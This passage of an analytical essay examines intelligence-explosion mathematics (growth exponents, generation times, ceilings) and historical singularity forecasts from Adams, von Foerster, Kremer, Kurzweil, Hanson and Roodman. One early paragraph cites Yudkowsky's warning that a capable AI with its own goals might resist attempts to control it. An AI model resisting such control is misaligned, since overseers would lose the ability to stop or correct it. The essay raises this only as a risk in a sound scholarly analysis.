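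Fermi was not surprised, however, because his theory let him predict the threshold. The steady neutron level is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its reciprocal falls to zero as k approaches 1. In AI research, human researchers correspond to the outside neutron source. While the loop is subcritical, AI multiplies their contribution, twofold at k = 0.5 and tenfold at k = 0.9. But no one has a theory of machine intelligence that can be used to predict how k changes with better algorithms or more computing power. Whether an observer can see a threshold coming depends on the observer's knowledge as well as on the pile, and the possibility of a hidden threshold is not evidence that one exists.

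The analogy breaks down after the threshold is crossed. In 28 minutes the Chicago reaction used up a negligible share of its uranium, so the ten-thousandth neutron was as easy to produce as the first. In research, each discovery leaves fewer ideas to find, like a fish taken from Thorstad's pond, and this lowers k. But k can also rise, because a more capable machine is better at finding ideas and some discoveries open up new areas of research. A reactor at a fixed setting has nothing like either effect. An AI loop could therefore pass k = 1, run for a dozen rounds and drop back below it, leveling off at 3 times human ability or at 300.

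Neutrons are also interchangeable, so their average number is meaningful. Turing wrote of "less than one idea in reply" without giving a rule for counting ideas, and until someone defines a unit, k is only a metaphor when applied to them. A theory with ten parts might count as one idea or ten, and a single insight might be worth more than the next thousand.

Finally, Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks will not try to push out a cadmium rod, whereas a capable AI with its own goals might resist attempts to control it. Competition can also discourage people from stopping AI development, whereas at Chicago one team controlled the only pile. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might block the creation of AI or AI+ because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would make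 it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

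## The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether a self-improving system speeds up or slows down depends on how its rate of progress changes as it becomes more capable. The simplest equation for this is

dA/dt = cA^p

where A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, and c is a positive constant. The growth exponent, p, determines how much a gain in capability helps with the next one. When A doubles, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

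### Growth exponents below, at and above 1

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. Capability still increases without limit, but only as a power of time. It grows linearly when p is 0 and roughly with the square of time when p is 0.5. If p is exactly 1, the rate stays at c and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

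To find that date, add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/(cA^p), so the climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/(cA^p), from A₀ to ∞, = 1/((p − 1)cA₀^(p−1))

The total is finite only if p is above 1. Because cA₀^(p−1) is the initial growth rate, t* is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and that rate. A system with p = 1.5 that starts out growing at 10 percent a year would reach infinity in 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 years. The table compares this system with two others that start at the same size and growth rate.

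| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

As in the earlier hyperbolic example, each doubling takes less time than the one before, about 71 percent as long at p = 1.5.

The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at exponents only slightly above 1. As p falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when p equals 1. With p = 1.01 and the same initial growth rate of 10 percent, the singularity is 1,000 years away. After the first century the growth rate has risen only to 11.1 percent, so the growth could easily be mistaken for exponential.

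### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a standard equation for the output of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 as part of what they call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad compared to fishing out a pond. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. In Jones's theory, technology can grow exponentially only because the population does.

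AI could change this by making research labour depend on technology. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that recent models have in common. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how much research work they get out of each unit of computing power. If the total computing power, C, stays fixed, then L = CA. Better software is equivalent to more researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

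dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β.

The literature on AI research usually reports a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that progress fades when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r is 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. The growth exponent has the same threshold, because

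p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1)

and β is positive. The two numbers are easy to confuse, especially as Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, and they give different information about timing. If r is 1.5 and β is 1, then p is 1.5, and a system growing at 10 percent a year is 20 years from infinity. If r is 1.5 and β is 0.2, then p is only 1.1 and the wait is 100 years.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through a much faster case, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives p = 1.39. If efficiency starts out growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, it becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The figures are illustrative, and they put λ above 1, whereas economists normally assume it is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Solomonoff (1985) gave an early argument for the higher value in an afterthought to *The time scale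 of artificial intelligence*. He suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk.

Ord points out that L = CA describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) sharpens this objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If researchers are interchangeable units, enough first-year computer science students must together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single pool of labour with a range of tasks, some of which only people can do.

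Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and let σ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now what the human researchers would produce by themselves. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. In the limit where tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the most AI can do is to make research ten times as productive, which is the bottleneck arithmetic that Thorstad relied on. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold.

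To avoid stalling at this limit, AI must keep taking over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, each 1 percent rise in technology makes computing power η percent more productive on the automated tasks and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent. Tadepalli proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if λη/β and λμ/((1−σ)β) are both above 1. When η is 1, λη/β equals the r of the fully automated model, so the first condition is the same as in that model, and reserving some tasks for humans adds the second. A singularity is possible even if AI never takes over the last task, because the human share can shrink fast enough. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training or experiments, so meeting both conditions would not guarantee an explosion.

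### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^p, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. If cA^p is replaced with any positive function f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). There is a singularity if this integral is finite; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. Growth is faster than any exponential if the growth rate f(A)/A rises without limit, which is a weaker condition than a finite integral.

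Some functions meet only the weaker condition. One example is dA/dt = A log A. Its growth rate, log A, has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A), also increases without limit. A therefore never becomes infinite in a finite time. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

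Moravec had found almost the same equation in 2003, and he noticed that squaring the logarithm was enough to restore the singularity. Kurzweil thought this kind of growth more realistic than growth with a power above 1. He reasoned, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that doubling a network's users doubles the number of people it is useful to, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. Ord suggests that AI researchers might similarly each contribute slightly more as their number grows. He concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort or a few harder problems could push growth out of it.

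In another of his examples, capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continues. The growth rate rises forever without any singularity, so an observer could easily misread the evidence.

### Why generation time matters

A differential equation assumes that every gain starts contributing to the next one immediately. But developers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help with its successor, so capability rises in steps, and the time between generations matters as much as the size of each step.

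Suppose each round of self-improvement takes a year. By any given date the system has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, so its capability is finite however large the gains become. If capability A follows dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite in finite time, but if it increases by A² once a year, it grows doubly exponentially and stays finite. Capability also stays finite if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a second.

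A singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years. By Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one. If the times have an infinite total, only finitely many rounds can finish by any date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can't rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many rounds.

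Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. The second does reach a singularity, although its nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 and time is measured in years, the first loop reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second has added about 2 by then, and only about 70 by the time it is halfway to its singularity. The theorem correctly identifies which loops reach a singularity, but it is a poor guide to how much they grow in the meantime.

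Doubling times cannot replace generation times here. If a loop always takes a year and multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half. It keeps halving towards zero, but capability is still finite in every year.

Li and colleagues reach the same result without steps. They keep the differential equation but let an improvement add to research labour only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still far faster than exponential growth. Their proof does not cover a system that also has some immediate feedback.

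That exception matters because AI research contains many loops. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the slow ones make no progress. Chan and colleagues consider training the most important of the slow steps, since a run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much either method can achieve. It seems nearly certain that some minimum delay will remain, though it could eventually fall below three months.

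### Solomonoff's doublings with and without a floor

Ord's main example of a shrinking generation time is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which machines design their own chips and their speed doubles after 2 years, then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, reaching infinity in year 4. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to retool.

| Year | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
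|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

The two histories are identical for three years and nine months. After that, the floor makes growth exponential instead of singular, at sixteenfold a year. Researchers who always took two years per doubling would have only a fourfold gain by year 4, so the floor prevents infinite speed but leaves most of the acceleration. A lower floor would hardly constrain growth. If a doubling could take as little as one day, speed would increase by a factor of about 10^110 in a year, and some other limit would have to stop it first.

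Solomonoff's own model was less tidy. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years with human researchers alone, and that the doubling time would fall to two years once the artificial computer scientists matched the human ones. Let N be the size of the whole community, with the human part as 1, let x be computing power per dollar, and let R be the rate of spending on AI. Then

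dN/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = aN

where a is about 0.173, the value that gives a four-year doubling when N is 1. Combining the two gives dN/dt = a(N² − 1)/2 + R, which behaves like the p = 2 equation once N is large. Infinity comes after four to five years if R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the initial price would buy the equivalent of the entire human community. It takes about 11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21 to 22 years at a hundredth. A hundredfold cut in the budget thus delays the singularity less than fivefold, because most of the later growth comes from cheaper computing.

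The weak assumption is that each doubling needs the same amount of work. As Thorstad's chip figures showed, the effort behind Moore's law had to keep rising. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how much the result depended on such assumptions. He first supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, as when a better algorithm, a better chip layout and smaller circuits multiply one another's gains. He judged this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he made computing power merely proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no singularity. When he made it proportional to the square of knowledge, there was a singularity again. The square relationship could arise if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge.

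Whether infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time depends on how quickly the generations get shorter. If the first generation lasts a year and the nth works n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months. If the nth works only n times as fast, the number of generations remains finite at every date, although more than 12,000 would pass in the first ten years.

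### How growth runs out

Ord divides the limits on real growth into ceilings on capability and limits on its speed. A ceiling bends the curve into an S. To see the effect, take the case with p = 1.5 that became infinite in year 20, and add a ceiling of 10,000:

dA/dt = 0.1A^1.5 × (1 − A/10,000)

For the first 18 years the extra factor makes almost no difference, and A reaches 100 at nearly the same time as it would without it. A passes 5,000 late in year 20 and 9,900 about five months after the original blow-up date. It no longer becomes infinite, but nearly all of its growth still takes place in a brief period around that date.

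Sandberg gives a physical limit of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram object a metre across could hold, around 100 doublings above a one-terabyte disk. Other limits on growth may be much closer. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and adds that a flaw in the initial system could stall the process even earlier. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and it could not predict a chaotic system for long. There is therefore no reason to assume that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level or at the highest level physics allows.

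The limits to growth can also rise. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) starts from the ordinary S-curve for a population and lets the number of people the earth can support rise as technology improves. If that number rises more than in proportion to the population, the S-curve turns into singular growth. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which each surge of growth would end in collapse unless an innovation raised the limit in time. The innovations have to arrive at ever shorter intervals, so a shortage of them would end the acceleration even if each limit could be raised.

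If something caps the amount that capability can gain in a year, growth eventually becomes linear, while a cap on the percentage growth rate eventually makes it exponential, as in Solomonoff's example with a floor.

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, a commentator whom Vinge identified as Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, claimed that a "simple resistive term" could make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead of humanity. Vinge thought that some supposedly immovable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. Nielsen (1998) objected in *Singularity* that the interruptions might only be temporary.

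As mathematics, Benford's claim depends on the form of the resistance. Consider hyperbolic growth that starts at size 1 and 1 percent a year and becomes infinite after 100 years. Subtract a constant upkeep cost of half a percent a year:

dA/dt = 0.01A² − 0.005A

The singularity now comes after 139 years. If upkeep is 1 percent or more, A never grows. This kind of drag creates a threshold, like a critical mass. It can keep growth from starting but cannot stop growth that is well under way, because the driving term grows with the square of A and the drag only in proportion to A. Resistance can prevent the infinity only if it catches up with the driving term as capability rises. Problems that multiply with the size and complexity of the system might do that, but occasional power failures would not.

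Combining a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability, Ord describes an explosion in phases:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
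- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each round improves capability by a constant percentage until the ceiling comes near. If the gains shrink from the start, as Thorstad expects, phase 1 could be short or never happen. Ord finds the constant percentage plausible but does not derive it from evidence. The phases are best read as what would happen if returns held up and a lack of time limited progress before a lack of ideas did.

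### What the infinity means

Some economists treat an infinite result as a reason to reject a model. Sandberg cites two papers on the growth of knowledge that rule out exponents above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and exponents below 1, because knowledge would then have started from nothing at a finite date in the past. That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that one can use an equation for a few decades without believing it holds for all time. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, not by whether it eventually gives an infinite result.

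People who build singular models treat the infinity as a sign that the model has stopped applying. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, but he expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold before that happened. Johansen and Sornette, like Hut, think a singularity signals a coming change of regime, and they expect friction and the finite size of real systems to smooth it out. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite.

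If growth follows an equation with a singularity at t*, the growth rate keeps rising while the equation holds, and a different growth pattern must replace it by t* at the latest. But t* does not determine how high capability will be when that happens. In the example with p = 1.5, where t* is year 20, the equation might fail in year 15, when capability has grown 16-fold, or a few months before year 20, when it has grown 10,000-fold.

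An infinite value of A may even be harmless, depending on what A measures. If A is the average time between a system's mistakes, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks. That could happen on simple tasks without the system being more intelligent than a person.

AI progress could be dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous, even though it would not change the shape of the growth curve.

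## Whether history traces a curve towards a singular date

A growth exponent above 1 implies a date at which growth would become infinite, and several writers have looked for that date in the historical record. Most used population or economic output, which scholars can roughly estimate for thousands of years. If these have grown super-exponentially all along, an intelligence explosion would continue an old pattern, and sceptics would have to explain why it should stop. Otherwise, the case for the Singularity has to rest on what AI itself can do.

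### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts to trace such a curve. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he measured progress by coal. World output had roughly doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, and each ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He found a similar rate for ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could cross the Atlantic using 30,000 horsepower for a small sum. Halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which Adams thought accurate enough.

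Doubling every ten years is exponential growth, which doesn't lead to any particular date. Adams got acceleration by assuming that earlier doublings were slower, taking 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, and he admitted that he lacked statistics for the years before 1820. If the movement went on for another generation, he wrote, "it would require a new social mind".

By January 1909, Henry Adams had calculated when human thought would reach its limit. In an essay reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, in which water turns abruptly into ice or steam, and applied it to human thought. He proposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the religious phase before it must have lasted 90,000.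 An electric phase would last √300, or about 17 and a half years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ended in 2000 rather than 1900, the limit would come in about 2025.

The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so measured in months the electric phase would have ended in 1905 instead of 1917. Repeated square roots also shrink towards 1 but never reach it, so every later phase would last more than a year and the series would never end. It stopped in 1921 only because Adams had run out of phases. He admitted that the scheme was loose, writing that if one arrangement of the formula failed to fit the facts, the physicist should try another and assign new values to the variables.

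### A doomsday for population

Half a century later, three researchers at the University of Illinois gave the idea a proper equation. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and in November 1960 they published the result in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may grow faster than a smaller one. Their best fit was

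N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power is so close to 1 that N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. In the notation of the growth equation, p is about 2. They gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. The economist Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that they first picked it somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

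The next table compares their formula with population estimates. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

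Von Foerster and his colleagues reported that their hyperbolic formula typically deviated by about 7 percent from their own 24 population estimates. The formula fits Kremer's figures well from 1800 to 1990, but for year 1 it gives little more than half the population he estimated. How well a hyperbola fits the distant past depends a good deal on which population estimates one uses.

For decades, world population was ahead of the schedule that predicted doomsday on November 13, 2026, as the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby pointed out in a 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was still ahead in 1994, halfway to that date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* Actual and predicted population diverged around 2000, as *End of the world in 2026?* points out. When the predicted day came last month, there were a little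 over 8 billion people.

Population growth dropped below the rate the formula requires in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before population itself fell behind. The required annual rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960 and 2.1 percent in 1980. By Kremer's figures, actual growth was 2 percent a year in the 1960s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. The formula was also bound to fail on biological grounds well before 2026, because from 2007 it required growth above 5 percent a year, and even the most fertile societies have had only about five or six births a year for every hundred people.

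Population stopped following the curve because of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Better food, sanitation and medicine first cut deaths, and population surges. Later, as incomes and schooling rise and most children survive, parents choose to have fewer of them. Kremer stresses that recent growth fell below the trend because people became richer, whereas earlier shortfalls came from wars, epidemics and tyranny. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected our great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" unless governments built a "peoplo-stat" to hold the birth rate down. Some governments did try to limit births, but fertility also fell in many countries where governments never tried.

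Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refits the curve with data up to 2023 and gets a similar singularity date, 2030. It finds that from 10,000 BC population at first grew exponentially, taking about 3,000 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then gradually became super-exponential, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. If that is right, the pattern that von Foerster traced through two millennia held for about three centuries.

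### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation is that a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve its technology faster, because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. For most of history, better technology in turn led to a larger population, because population rose until income per person was back near subsistence.

Writing N for population and A for technology, Kremer's simplest model has output AN^α on a fixed amount of land. The power α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Keeping income per person constant then gives

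growth rate of N = gN/(1 − α)

so the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, as in von Foerster's curve. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people.

The model's loop depends on the number of people among whom ideas can spread, even slowly, so it doesn't imply that populous countries must be inventive or rich. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because its institutions and skills let it use other countries' inventions.

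Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods from a million years ago to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. That calculation gives a decade in the twentieth century as much weight as hundreds of thousands of years in the Stone Age. When he weighted the periods by length, the share fell to 62 percent. The relationship was still clear, and it also appeared in three other sets of population estimates.

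A second test compared separate regions instead of using world totals. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If these regions began with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land area, the larger ones should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farms and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population had no influence, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24.

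One chance in 24 is suggestive, but it comes from a single ordering of four places that differed in much besides size. The Old World, for instance, had more large animals that people could tame. Kremer's model also predicts population density, but the ranking by density is less clear at the bottom. In 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Estimates for Tasmania run from 0.018 to 0.074, so it may have been more crowded than the mainland. Still, the experiment gives direct evidence about cause, which a curve through world population cannot. A theory in which technology speeds up everywhere regardless of population does not explain why the large regions led.

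Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so when technology improves fast enough, income per person rises. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, so population growth falls and the model never reaches infinity.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended the argument from people to evolution in general. He argued that any evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its rate of progress increases exponentially. Each method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve until it runs out of potential, and then another replaces it. He counted five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He estimated that the overall pace of progress was doubling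 every decade, so progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

His evidence comes in two parts of unequal quality. For computing he had measurements of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, which he used to plot the speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explained the rising rate with a simple model in which computing power adds to knowledge of how to build computers, while spending on computing also grows exponentially. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The solution printed in the essay is slightly different, with the square of time in the exponent, so its growth rate rises only linearly. Neither curve becomes infinite at any date.

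The other part is a list of milestones. The first steps of life took billions of years, and the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands of years, and sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. Kurzweil plots how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line.

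Almost any list of events that thins out with distance into the past will make history seem to accelerate towards the present. If someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before. On Kurzweil's axes they form a straight line towards the date the list was made. A scholar who chose events the same way in 1500 would have seen history accelerating towards 1500. Recent events are better documented and seem more distinct, so a list-maker may count the World Wide Web as one milestone and a million years of stone tools as another. Kurzweil later combined fifteen lists by different people to show that the trend did not depend on his own choices, but all fifteen could still share a bias because every list-maker was looking back from roughly the same time. A fairer test would fix a criterion in advance, such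 as energy use per person, and apply it to every era.

The plot is also inconsistent with Kurzweil's account of the Singularity. If gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to the time left before some date, infinitely many milestones fit in before it, and the date is a mathematical singularity. If the gaps halve every decade, as he says elsewhere, they never reach zero. Kurzweil took the second view, writing that from a mathematical perspective there would be no rupture and growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". People whose minds had not been enhanced would still perceive a break in history.

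Kurzweil's curve has no threshold in it. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, describes progress as reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But the place where an exponential seems to bend depends only on the scale of the chart. A double exponential speeds up even in percentage terms, but it has no point at which one regime gives way to another. Something outside the curve has to mark the threshold, such as machines overtaking human intelligence. The argument then depends on that event, and the milestones add little.

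In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objects that such visions of history can be neither verified nor falsified. That is a fair objection to the cosmic story, since nobody has defined a unit of progress for it. It applies less to the work on computers, because a forecast of how much calculation $1,000 will buy in a given year can turn out to be wrong.

### Hanson's growth modes

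Acceleration might also come in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) observed that historians usually describe a sequence of eras, each with its own steady pace. He tested this on 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. In his preferred model, three exponentials were enough to fit the data.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth while it dominated |
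|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | unfinished |

A new mode starts as a small sector within the old economy and grows at its own rate until it makes up most of the whole. In Hanson's fit, farming replaced hunting fairly sharply, presumably because the two competed for land and labour. Industry has taken over much more gradually, so it begins to dominate only in 2020, and actual growth when Hanson wrote was slower than industry's 6.3-year doubling time would imply. His average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison slightly favours Hanson's model, because its three exponentials and two transitions have about eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

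If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of the ratios that separated earlier modes, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the estimate rests on only three ratios, one of which compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. The same method predicts timing much less well. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's alternative fit, with four exponentials, gave candidate dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162, and doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years.

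We can now check one prediction of Hanson's preferred fit. In his formula, when two modes contribute equally, the economy grows at the average of their separate rates. The fit has farming and industry contributing equally in 2020, so world output should by then have been growing at about 5.5 percent a year, fast enough to double in 12 or 13 years. By Roodman's figures, the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Either the industrial mode is slower than Hanson estimated or something is holding it back. This is a reason to distrust his 6.3-year doubling time for industry and the forecasts in weeks that he derived from it, though it does not refute the general idea of growth modes.

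In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson still expects that within a century or so the economy will change, in less than five years, to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. He calls the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

### Roodman's random histories

Most people who fit hyperbolas draw a smooth curve and treat every departure from it as error. Roodman wanted to know how far history might have strayed from the curve by chance, since an epidemic or a change of climate could have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He therefore modelled world output as a process with a random shock at every instant. Apart from the shocks and a term for depreciation, output follows the same equation as capability in the models of runaway growth. He found a growth exponent, p, of 1.55 (standard error 0.05), using estimates of output going back to 10,000 BC.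 Each doubling of output therefore makes the percentage growth rate about 1.46 times as high.

When Roodman's fitted model starts from output in 2019, the chance that the shocks keep output from ever becoming infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The median date at which it becomes infinite is 2047. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance of annual growth reaching 30 percent by 2043.

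These results assume that the equation is right, so the tiny probability is not evidence about whether it is. Roodman reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted for them. In a well-calibrated model only about a fifth would, so recorded history is smoother than real history should be under the model. One likely reason is that scholars without evidence for a given century fill the gap with a smooth guess.

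The recent past fits the model less well. Without the shocks, the model would need growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 to produce an explosion 28 years later. Actual growth over the previous two decades was a little over half that. At the actual rate, the explosion would be about 50 years away, and if growth stays the same, it will still be about 50 years away a decade from now. In another summary of the paper, Roodman acknowledges that the model has trouble with the stable growth of recent decades.

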